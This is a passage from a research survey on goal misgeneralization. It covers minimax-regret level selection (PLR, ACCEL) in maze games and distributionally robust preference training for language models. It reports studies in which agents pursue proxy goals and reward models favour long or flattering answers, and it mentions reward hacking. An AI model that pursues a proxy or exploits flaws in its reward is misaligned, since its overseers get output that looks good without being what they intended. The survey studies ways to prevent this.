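Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that irreducible regret can also stop learning early, a problem they call regret stagnation. In their main example, some levels are T-shaped mazes where the agent can't tell which of two ends has the goal. It earns 1 for the right end and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. In ordinary mazes, reward and regret are both at most 0.9. Once the agent guesses evenly in the T-shaped mazes,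 an adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing them, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. The agent then rarely or never practices the ordinary mazes, where it could still improve.

In one experiment, an agent played a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. A correct pull earned 1 and a wrong pull −1. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct. In the others it couldn't, and the rewards were ten times as large. Random guessing in the hidden levels has a regret of about 19.7, while the worst policy in the visible levels has a regret of only 2. Minimax regret therefore doesn't constrain behavior in the visible levels. An agent trained on high-regret levels practiced almost exclusively on hidden ones and failed when it could see the correct lever.

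Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy that works in rounds. They first find a minimax regret policy and fix its behavior for every sequence of observations that can occur in the levels the adversary chose. Then they remove those levels, minimize the largest regret over the rest, and repeat. No round increases regret in the levels already removed or the largest regret among those that remain. In the lever game, this method solved the visible levels perfectly and did no worse on the hidden ones. In the coin game, the first round would deal with invisible coins, leaving only visible coins for the second. The lowest achievable maximum regret in that round is 0, so the agent would have to get every visible coin.

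The method requires the agent and adversary to reach an equilibrium in each round, but there is no guarantee that they will. It also requires knowing whether a sequence of observations could have occurred in the earlier levels. The researchers deliberately built their tests to have high irreducible regret, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that in some of those benchmarks, a single policy can do well on every level. Another is that current methods measure regret imperfectly, which makes stagnation less of a problem.

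### Access, rewards and the strength of the adversary

The regret theorem also assumes that the adversary can reach distinguishing levels. If it can choose only among levels with the coin at position 10, the agent that goes right has zero regret on every available distribution. Minimax regret then gives no more protection than average reward, and the lemma on tied goals from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still applies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this case needs other assumptions and point to work in which an agent asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

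The reward must also be correct in levels where the coin is not at the end of the row. If a faulty program rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the row in those levels, minimax regret would reliably produce an agent that moves right.

If the adversary always comes within δ of the largest regret, the deployment shortfall is still at most ε + δ. With a tolerance of ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.12. But an adversary that never chooses a distinguishing level would measure zero regret for a policy whose true regret is above 0.8. Then δ is also above 0.8, and the bound no longer rules out the proxy goal.

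The adversary also has to measure regret, which requires the best achievable return in each level. As *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) explains, finding the optimal policy is intractable, so practical methods approximate regret. One common score replaces the best achievable return with the highest return seen so far in the level. In the coin game, this can hide the proxy goal. If the agent has never stopped on a displaced coin, the highest return seen there is 0 and the estimated regret is about 0, just as it would be if the coin were unreachable. Stopping on the coin once by chance would correct the estimate, so the method depends on exploration.

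Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training a second agent and subtracting the first agent's return from the second's. They prove that, at equilibrium, the first agent does at least as well as the second in every level. This is a weaker guarantee than low regret, because the second agent may also perform poorly. If the agents have the same inductive biases and both learn to go right, the estimated regret is zero even when the coin has moved.

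*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well two common estimates of regret identify useful levels, using 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. The estimate based on the highest past return correlated slightly with the success rate and not at all with how much the agent could still learn. The estimate based on errors in the agent's reward predictions correlated only weakly with how much it could still learn. As a result, the agent spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings where the researchers could compute it, so the problem is in how regret is estimated rather than in using it as the objective.

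One alternative is to train on levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This beat the regret-based methods on four navigation tasks, but it is a doubtful defense against a proxy goal. Levels score 0 if the agent has mastered them or if it never succeeds on them. An agent that always goes right has a success rate of 0 when the coin has moved, so those levels score 0, just as impossible levels do, even though true regret would be highest on them.

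*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that an agent is guaranteed to be able to solve every solvable level if the agent and adversary converge and the reward meets certain conditions. Convergence is necessary even when regret is measured exactly. Beukman and colleagues point out that finite games always have an equilibrium, but that training may not reach it.

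### Regret and harm

A regret bound measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, which is not the same as how much harm it does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other points of comparison. The baseline value, V_base, is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, V_orth, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the building game Minecraft, for example, the baseline might be a city that a player keeps improving, and the orthogonal value might come from blocks in random places. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

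$$V\le(1-\eta)\,V_{\text{base}}+\eta\,V_{\text{orth}}.$$

Suppose the best achievable return is 1, the baseline is 0.9 and the orthogonal value is 0.1. A shortfall above 0.8 leaves a return below 0.2, which is catastrophic to a degree of at least 0.875. A shortfall of 0.02 leaves 0.98, which is better than having no agent. If the baseline were 0.99, though, the same shortfall would be slightly worse than having no agent. In the coin game, having no agent earns 0, and so does going right when the coin has moved, so the regret of 1 is a missed benefit rather than a harm.

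## Experiments with game-playing agents

The regret theorems assume an adversary that can find distinguishing levels. Researchers have supplied such levels either by mixing some into the training levels or by having a program search for them.

### Varied levels and varied coin positions

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts. Because the layouts varied, it learned to cross levels it had never seen. But the coin was always in the same position, so training did not determine whether the agent would learn to pursue the coin or that position.

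Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels was enough to make the agent much less likely to skip the coin in test levels, and larger shares helped more. They separated runs in which the agent died or got stuck from runs in which it reached the end without the coin, so the improvement was in the agent's goal and not just in its skill. They did not test shares between 0 and 2%.

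Shah and colleagues varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% also got coins placed anywhere else.

Both sets of training levels are close to the original ones in transport distance. When coins are spread over the last 20% of the level, the average coin is 10% of the level's length from the end, compared with about 50% for coins placed anywhere. When 2% of coins are moved to random places, the average distance is about 1%. A small transport ball would therefore contain training distributions that are known to work in CoinRun, even though the deployment distribution lies far outside it. The adversary might still choose other distributions, because it maximizes loss rather than how instructive the levels are.

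Varying the goal's position only near its usual place worked less well in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained the mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. Widening the region improved the mouse's results in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

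Training can also lack variety in features other than position. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because it included periods without monsters. The 25-step episodes had contained some evidence about the intended goal, since the agent earned reward for apples and never for shields, but an agent that overvalued shields lost little reward in them.

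In each case the designers knew which variation to add. Shah and colleagues consider anticipating every relevant kind of variation before deployment a core difficulty, and point out that people often fail at this even for image classifiers. Automatically searching for levels where the agent does badly would reduce the need for such foresight.

### Three mazes with built-in proxy goals

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such searches in three mazes adapted from Langosco and colleagues' games. Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and the agent sees all of it. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary random sampling began to produce the intended behavior.

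| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10% |

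In the game Keys and Chests, an agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Picking up every key is sensible when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested every agent on newly generated distinguishing levels. Agents that scored low on these levels went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, but still did well on ordinary levels. Their failures were therefore due to goal misgeneralization rather than lost skill.

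The thresholds for random sampling depend partly on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object. The researchers marked the dish on six grids and the cheese on one, to bias learning toward the dish. When they marked the dish on only one grid, every method was somewhat robust even with a small share of distinguishing levels. Adding grids made random sampling much more likely to fail but hardly affected the methods that select levels. A threshold of 1% or 10% is therefore specific to a particular game and network, and designers of other systems can't use it to determine how many distinguishing examples they need.

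### How PLR and ACCEL select levels

Random sampling, which the researchers call domain randomization, draws new levels from the fixed training mixture and trains on all of them. The first alternative, prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of round:

1. Draw new levels from the training mixture, let the agent play them without learning, and estimate its regret on each. Levels with high regret replace levels with lower regret in the buffer.
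2. Draw levels from the buffer, favoring those with high regret, train the agent on them, and update the estimates.

The second, ACCEL, adds a third step. After each training round, it makes 12 small random changes to the levels the agent has just played, estimates the agent's regret on the changed levels, and keeps those with the highest estimates. In the main experiments, these changes could add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting position, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

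Copying levels matters because distinguishing levels can be rare. If each of the 256 games running in parallel receives one new level per update, random sampling draws about 1.6 million levels in a run of 200 million steps. If 0.001% of them are distinguishing, that is about 16 levels, far too few to affect the average reward noticeably. PLR can replay those few levels many times. ACCEL can also turn one of them into hundreds of variants with different walls, all with the cheese away from the corner. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret on the variants stays high and they remain in the buffer.

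Neither method is told what the proxy goal is. Both need an estimate of regret, though, and the researchers compared two:

$$\hat G_{\text{observed}}=\text{highest return so far}-\text{latest average return},$$

$$\hat G_{\text{exact}}=\text{best possible return}-\text{latest average return}.$$

The first estimate works in any game, but it is too low if the agent has never done well in the level. The second is exact but requires solving the level. In the two cheese mazes, a standard shortest-path algorithm does this. In Keys and Chests, a program checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. Few practical tasks can be solved in a similar way, so the researchers treat the exact estimate as a stand-in for better estimators that do not yet exist.

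### Where each method fails

Selecting levels by regret usually lowered the share of distinguishing levels that training needed. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimate worked at 1%, a tenth of what random sampling needed, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three mazes at every positive share, down to 0.001%. PLR with the observed maximum was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. With one exception, the adversaries trained the agent on distinguishing levels much more often than they appeared in the mixture, which is how the protection should work in theory. As these levels became rarer, each adversary selected fewer of them, and every combination except ACCEL with the exact maximum failed at some positive share.

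The exception was Keys and Chests with the observed maximum, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling. A level with ten keys and only three chests seldom gives a high return by luck, so the highest return so far stays well below what is possible, and the estimated regret is too low. Ordinary levels with ten chests produce lucky runs more often. An adversary using this estimate can therefore wrongly choose the ordinary levels, and ACCEL can make the mistake worse by copying them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is why ACCEL was affected even more than PLR.

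Pursuing the proxy goal in this game also mostly just delays the agent. Reward shrinks by 0.1% per step, so opening a chest 50 steps late reduces its value by about 5%, unless the agent reaches the 128-step limit. Such small losses are easy to miss when the regret estimate is noisy. A regret-based search may therefore have more trouble finding a proxy that slightly reduces reward in many situations than one that eliminates it in a few.

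Simply training for longer helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, random sampling gradually stopped failing as training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower percentages, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. In the two cheese mazes, the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for random sampling, because they also play levels without learning from them. This extra computation does not explain their advantage, since random sampling fell short even with more than seven times as many training steps.

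### Blind spots

Average scores can hide positions where the agent always fails. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one trained agent from each setting on 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with stronger methods or larger shares of distinguishing levels succeeded at more positions, but some agents that did well overall consistently failed at certain positions.

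If an agent failed at just one of the 122 positions, its average score would fall by less than 1%, while its regret at that position could be close to the maximum. This agent would not be close to a minimax regret policy by the standard of the regret theorem, and the failure would return if a deployment setting put the cheese there. Current methods make such positions rarer but don't rule them out.

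The researchers also tried restricting the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a small region around the corner, then testing agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Random sampling scored poorly for every region size. The regret-based methods trained on the distinguishing levels more often than they appeared in the mixture, and in some cases the resulting agents also found cheese far from the corner. Replaying these levels can make up for their rarity, but when they all have cheese near the corner, success in the rest of the maze still depends on how the network generalizes.

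### Edits that create distinguishing levels

When no training level is distinguishing, PLR has none to select, and neither does ACCEL if its edits preserve the type of level. The researchers therefore let ACCEL's last edit move the cheese to a random position or, in Keys and Chests, choose at random which object was scarce. With this change, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the training mixture had none, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization. The adversary found these levels with both estimates of regret.

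An intermediate version shows that performance depends on the editor. Its last edit also reset the position of the cheese, but placed it away from the corner only as often as the training mixture did. As a result, its copies of rare distinguishing levels usually had the cheese back in the corner, and it did worse than the version whose edits didn't move the cheese.

The edits determine which new levels can be reached, much as the transport cost determines which distributions fall within a ball. Designers could use this method without knowing that the corner was a proxy, but they had to build an editor that could move the cheese.

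### Maximin reward and unsolvable mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran PLR and two versions of ACCEL with an adversary that chose levels for low reward instead of high regret. This requires only a small code change, because the adversary ranks levels by the agent's latest return and doesn't have to estimate the best possible return. With this adversary, training failed almost completely. The agents did badly on both distinguishing and ordinary levels in both games the researchers tried.

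The adversary quickly filled its buffer with levels where the agent earned nothing. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the buffer was mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of newly generated ordinary levels. This share fell to about half when distinguishing levels were common, partly because walls block a corner more easily than an open position. The researchers think the main reason for the failure is that an agent that never receives a reward gets no information about how to improve. The regret-based methods quickly dropped unsolvable mazes.

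The theory predicted a different problem, that a skilled agent could pursue the proxy goal and still be optimal for maximin reward, but these agents did not become skilled enough to show it. The runs are evidence that worst-case reward can prevent learning, but they provide little evidence about which goal a successfully trained maximin agent would have.

They also used no ambiguity set, so the adversary could fill its buffer with whatever levels scored lowest. A reweighting set with a maximum weight of 2 would have kept the unsolvable share of ordinary levels to about 36%. A transport ball might help less than hoped, because two walls are enough to seal off a corner, and a cost that counts changed squares would therefore place many unsolvable mazes close to solvable ones. Moving the cheese also changes two squares, so such a cost would not favor that useful change over adding the two walls.

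### Small mazes and known proxies

The researchers built each of these games to contain a particular proxy goal, and they knew what to measure. An agent that passed could have been following another proxy that the test levels did not separate from the intended goal. Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents to study which goals emerge from different training histories, but they did not test a robust objective.

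The agents were also small enough to train on one graphics processor in under two hours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that regret-based training should improve as systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding or constructing rare situations that expose a proxy goal. Greater capability would plausibly improve the search, but it is less clear that it would provide a correct reward, which the games compute in every maze, or the best achievable return, which is harder to calculate in larger tasks. They also warn that training which makes skills more robust without correcting the goal leaves a more capable agent pursuing the wrong goal.

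A search of research preprints in late 2026 found no independent replication of these experiments.

### The missing test of a transport ball

The same search found no experiment that trained an agent against a transport ball and then checked whether it had learned a proxy goal. PLR and ACCEL do not limit how far the selected levels may be from the original distribution. Their results support training on adversarially chosen levels, but they do not show whether training inside a transport ball would work or how large the ball would have to be.

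Research on transport distance in reinforcement learning has mostly dealt with a different kind of uncertainty, about the dynamics, the rules that determine what happens after each action. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the ball around a simulator's dynamics. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) also starts from uncertain dynamics, and *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) applies a ball to the scenarios that determine the next state when dispatching electric vehicles. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm whose movements have slightly different effects from those of the arm used in training.

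This kind of robustness protects an agent's skill. In CoinRun, an adversary that made jumps shorter or the ground more slippery would train the agent to jump better, but the agent could still ignore the coin as long as it stayed at the end of the level. If the state description included the coin's position, an adversary could in principle move the coin between steps. Designers would have to assign that change a small penalty, and a penalty chosen to represent imprecise motors would not be small for moving the coin.

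The closest match puts the ball around whole training environments. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, trained simulated robots to swing up a pendulum using camera images and to grasp objects. Their method, DRAGEN, repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to compress each environment, such as the shape of a mug, into a short code and to reconstruct the environment from it. A second network learns to predict from the code how badly the current policy will do.
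2. Change the codes by gradient ascent to raise the predicted cost, with a penalty for moving far from the original, and turn the results into new environments.
3. Add these environments to the training set and continue training the policy.

DRAGEN measures distance between the codes of environments, which keeps the new environments realistic. Changing pixels or surface points directly would mostly produce noise, while changing a mug's code can produce a mug with a smaller opening. DRAGEN also limits how steeply the predicted cost can change with the code, so that environments with very different costs are also far apart in distance. In grasping tests on a real robot, policies trained with DRAGEN did better than policies trained on randomly varied environments.

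These experiments tested skill, since a robot that drops a mug is not pursuing another goal. DRAGEN recomputes the cost in simulation for each new environment, which avoids outdated labels. In the coin game, however, a network that has only reconstructed levels with the coin at the end may be unable to generate levels with it anywhere else. An agent that goes right also has zero cost in every training level, so gradient ascent would have no gradient to follow, or only the gradient from occasional mistakes with enemies and jumps.

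## Robust reward and preference learning in language models

DRAGEN could use a simulator to recompute the cost of every new environment. No such program exists to score most language model answers, so developers train on human judgments instead, which cover only the responses that someone rated.

### From ratings to a trained model

A rater sees a prompt x with two responses and picks one. Call the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score s, and that

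$$\Pr(y^+\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A response that scores 1 point higher than its rival wins 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to estimate s. They then train the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and minimizes

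$$\ell(\theta,z)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(z)\big),\qquad h_\theta(z)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

Here z is the prompt with its two responses, and h measures how much training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to h.

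Distribution shift can come from new prompts or from users whose preferences differ from the raters'. Training can also cause it, because as the language model changes, it produces responses unlike any that people rated, and the reward model must still score them.

Rated pairs can fail to distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one, just as the coin levels did. If the preferred response is always both more accurate and longer, "prefer accurate answers" and "prefer long answers" fit the data equally well. A rated pair with a short, correct response and a long, wrong one would distinguish the two.

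### Reweighting the rated pairs

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* makes both stages of RLHF robust, using a reweighting set based on total variation, the share of probability that has to change place. Training the reward model repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of n rated pairs and compute the loss ℓᵢ of each.
2. Find the weights qᵢ, adding up to 1, that maximize Σ qᵢℓᵢ while ½ Σ |qᵢ − 1/n| stays within the radius r.
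3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ qᵢℓᵢ.

The adversary does best by moving a share r of the weight from the easiest pairs to the hardest one. In a batch of ten with r = 0.2, the hardest pair's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the two easiest pairs drop out. At r = 1, each step trains only on the hardest pair. The second stage reweights prompts the same way, favoring those where the language model's own response scores low after the drift penalty.

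The researchers trained Gemma-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on 400,000 items from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Radius | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
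| Ordinary training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best average score was only 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training, and each average had a standard error of about half a point. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, but the researchers say they don't know why. Chat-Hard is the most relevant to reliance on proxies because it includes pairs where the worse response looks better on the surface. Accuracy on Chat-Hard was already below chance and fell further at a radius of 0.2.

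Large radii also made training erratic. In one run at r = 1, accuracy on the seven reasoning subsets ranged from 71% to 85%, but the five-run average for reasoning was below 45%. Batches dominated by one pair would plausibly cause this instability.

The robust version of DPO improved most on test pairs from Unified-Feedback, its training distribution, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.5% at radius r = 1. On MT Bench, which is outside that distribution, accuracy peaked at 64.4% with r = 0.4, up from 61.1%. On HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the best radius raised accuracy by 1.4 points and the largest lowered it by 4.7. Protection against shift can't explain an improvement on the training distribution, so at least part of the benefit must have another cause. Robust policy optimization with r = 0.1 added 1.2 points on HHH Alignment and 1.7 on MT Bench but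 nothing on Unified-Feedback.

### A transport ball over text

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two robust versions of DPO. One of them, KLDPO, uses a Kullback–Leibler ball and weights each pair in proportion to exp((ℓᵢ − average loss)/τ), where ℓᵢ is the pair's loss. If one pair's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, it gets 22% more weight at τ = 0.05 and about seven times the weight at τ = 0.005.

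WDPO uses a transport ball, with the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_r(\hat P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta(Z))\big].$$

Searching for the worst nearby text is impractical, so Xu and colleagues replace the search with the small-radius approximation, which adds a penalty on the slope of the loss. Text reaches the model as a sequence of whole numbers, which have no slope. They therefore measure it at the embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts each piece of text. For large models, a training step works as follows:

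1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss of each pair.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the embeddings.
3. Add r times the squared size of the gradient to the loss.
4. Update θ to reduce the total.

The approximation requires the square root of the average squared gradient over the whole batch. Each processor holds only a few pairs, which makes its estimate of that average noisy, so the researchers drop the root. This weakens the penalty when gradients are small. A gradient of size 0.1 adds 0.01r to the loss instead of 0.1r.

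This penalty is a doubtful defense against a proxy such as length, for two reasons. First, as in the coin game, it shrinks where the proxy already fits the data, here because the gradient contains the factor σ(−βh), which is close to zero once the model strongly favors the preferred response. Second, changing embeddings alters the words but not their number, so a score that depended only on length would have zero slope and incur no penalty, while a score that responded to content would be penalized. These conclusions follow from the algorithm, and no experiment has tested them.

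The accompanying theorem shows that the parameters of a simplified policy approach the robust optimum as data accumulate, provided the differences between paired responses vary in every direction of the model's features. A perfect proxy violates this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover that case either. For example, if length and accuracy are two of the features and always differ by the same amount, the data can't be used to separate them.

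In the smallest of their three kinds of experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write text using a reward that mixed fear and anger, with 90% of the weight on fear. As the test reward moved toward anger, DPO's score dropped sharply while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. This shift changes the intended goal, so even a model that had learned its training goal perfectly would do badly. The result therefore shows that WDPO and KLDPO found a useful compromise between two goals, not that they avoided learning a proxy.

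The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 qualities. Llama models with 1 billion parameters were trained on preferences that combined two of these qualities. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five test scores, three of which were not used in training.

In the third experiment, Llama models of three sizes were trained on ArmoRM's overall score and then tested on six standard ability tests. The table shows the share of correct answers on three of those tests, using the robustness setting that gave the best results on instruction following.

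| Model size and method | Following instructions | Competition mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 1 billion, KLDPO | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1 billion, WDPO | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 3 billion, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
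| 8 billion, KLDPO | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

After DPO, the largest model did worse at mathematics than the smallest. DPO probably damaged a skill the largest model already had, and KLDPO avoided the damage. The models' scores before preference training would settle this, but the comparison leaves them out. Stopping DPO sooner doesn't explain KLDPO's gain on instructions, since the smallest model scored 0.48 after two, four and six passes through the data.

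### Fresh responses and filtered examples

Both versions of DPO learn from a fixed set of responses. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, start from REBEL, a method in which the current model π_t writes two new responses, a and a′, to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then fits the change in the responses' relative probability to the difference in their scores:

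$$\ell=\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|x)}{\pi_t(a|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a'|x)}{\pi_t(a'|x)}\Big]-\big[s(x,a)-s(x,a')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where η controls the size of the update. Their DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst case of this loss over a transport, Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared ball. Under coverage conditions like those of Xu and colleagues, they prove that halving the error in the parameters takes about four times as much data for the first two balls, compared with 16 times in the earlier theorem. They also point out that the earlier proof applies bounds for fixed parameters to parameters chosen from the data.

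Fresh responses deal with one source of shift, but a reward model still scores them. If the reward model overrates long answers, the loss can be high just because the language model hasn't yet learned to favor length, and the robust weights would then push it harder toward longer answers.

Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion and ArmoRM tests, where their robust variants performed better than both DPO and plain REBEL. They also trained on one collection of prompts and tested on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. Here the win rate is the share of pairs for which training raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it doesn't measure the quality of text the model generates. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates were 72.1% for DPO, 73.5% for WDPO, 74.1% for KLDPO and 73.8% for REBEL. The robust versions of REBEL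 reached 76.1% with the transport ball, 76.4% with Kullback–Leibler and 77.3% with chi-squared.

Another source of shift is AI-written training data, which can differ from what people prefer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address it with a method called DoRA. They train classifiers to recognize human-preferred responses and use the results to give each example a calibration weight c(z). The robust loss is

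$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\big(c(z_i)\,\ell_i/\lambda\big)\Big),$$

where a smaller λ puts more emphasis on high losses. An example with a high loss counts for little if its responses don't resemble preferred ones, which limits the influence of mislabeled data.

The classifier can also learn a proxy. If preferred responses are usually long, it may identify them by length, and DoRA would then give a low weight to the rare pairs in which the shorter response was better. This would discount the evidence against the proxy, as filtering out high-loss examples can.

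GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers against reference answers from the datasets. For Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, DoRA raised the win rate of LIRE, a method that learns from lists of responses, from 72.8% to 84.0%. On summarization, it lowered LIRE's win rate from 82.5% to 81.0%. On HH-RLHF, robust weighting alone scored 65.0%, well below ordinary LIRE, while calibration alone scored 80.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from calibration, though adding robust weighting to it helped.

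In a comparison of pairwise methods on the same data, DoRA raised DPO's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sahu and Wells's 8-billion-parameter figures for DPO and WDPO exactly match those that Zhu and colleagues report for DPO and a different robust method, under a different measure. The smaller model's results are therefore safer evidence for DRO-REBEL.

### Difficult parts of a response

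*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the worst-case objective within each response. Its method, DRTO, cuts a response into at most eight spans, at points where the model gave its own next token a probability below 5%. Such points often mark a new step in the reasoning. DRTO averages the training loss over each span and gives more weight to spans with high loss. The chi-squared version minimizes the average span loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the span losses.

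The baseline, RTO, already gives each token a separate reward. Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on familiar school problems, the same problems with a changed prompt format, Spanish translations and harder competition problems. DRTO did at least as well as RTO on every test and gained 4.4 points on the competition problems. Training with DRTO took 16% to 17% longer.

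The picture was more mixed in programming, where they used Qwen3-8B.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 87.8% | 60.6% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on example solutions | 84.8% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| DPO | 78.1% | 70.6% | 24.1% |
| DRTO, chi-squared | 88.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| DRTO, Kullback–Leibler | 85.4% | 70.2% | 40.5% |

On LiveCodeBench, the Kullback–Leibler version only matched ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions. All these tests, including the Spanish one, measure skill.

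### Whether the models learned a better goal

None of the five studies tests whether a model follows the intended goal or an identified proxy when the two conflict. Xu and colleagues leave reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, to future work. Their ability tests and those of Jin and colleagues mostly measure skill, and robust DPO's improvement on familiar data looks more like better fitting.

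DoRA's result on AlpacaEval 2 comes closest to a check on a named proxy, in this case answer length. AlpacaEval 2 reports win rates with and without a statistical correction for length. DoRA raised LIRE's raw win rate from 29.4% to 32.0% and its corrected rate from 28.7% to 31.3%. The answers became about 9% longer, but the two gains are almost equal, so length explains little of the improvement. With two other training methods, the corrected rate rose by 0.1 points for one and fell by 0.5 points for the other. The correction removes the effect of the judge's preference for longer answers from the score, but it doesn't test whether the model would choose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one.

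Other researchers have trained reward models against known proxies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues exaggerated the length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness of responses, one feature at a time. Reward models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's about 40% of the time. Adding training pairs that label the exaggerated response as worse cut the average disagreement from about 39% to 33%, with little change on RewardBench. The gain is modest, but the test pairs isolate the proxy, so the result is direct evidence of what the reward model prefers.

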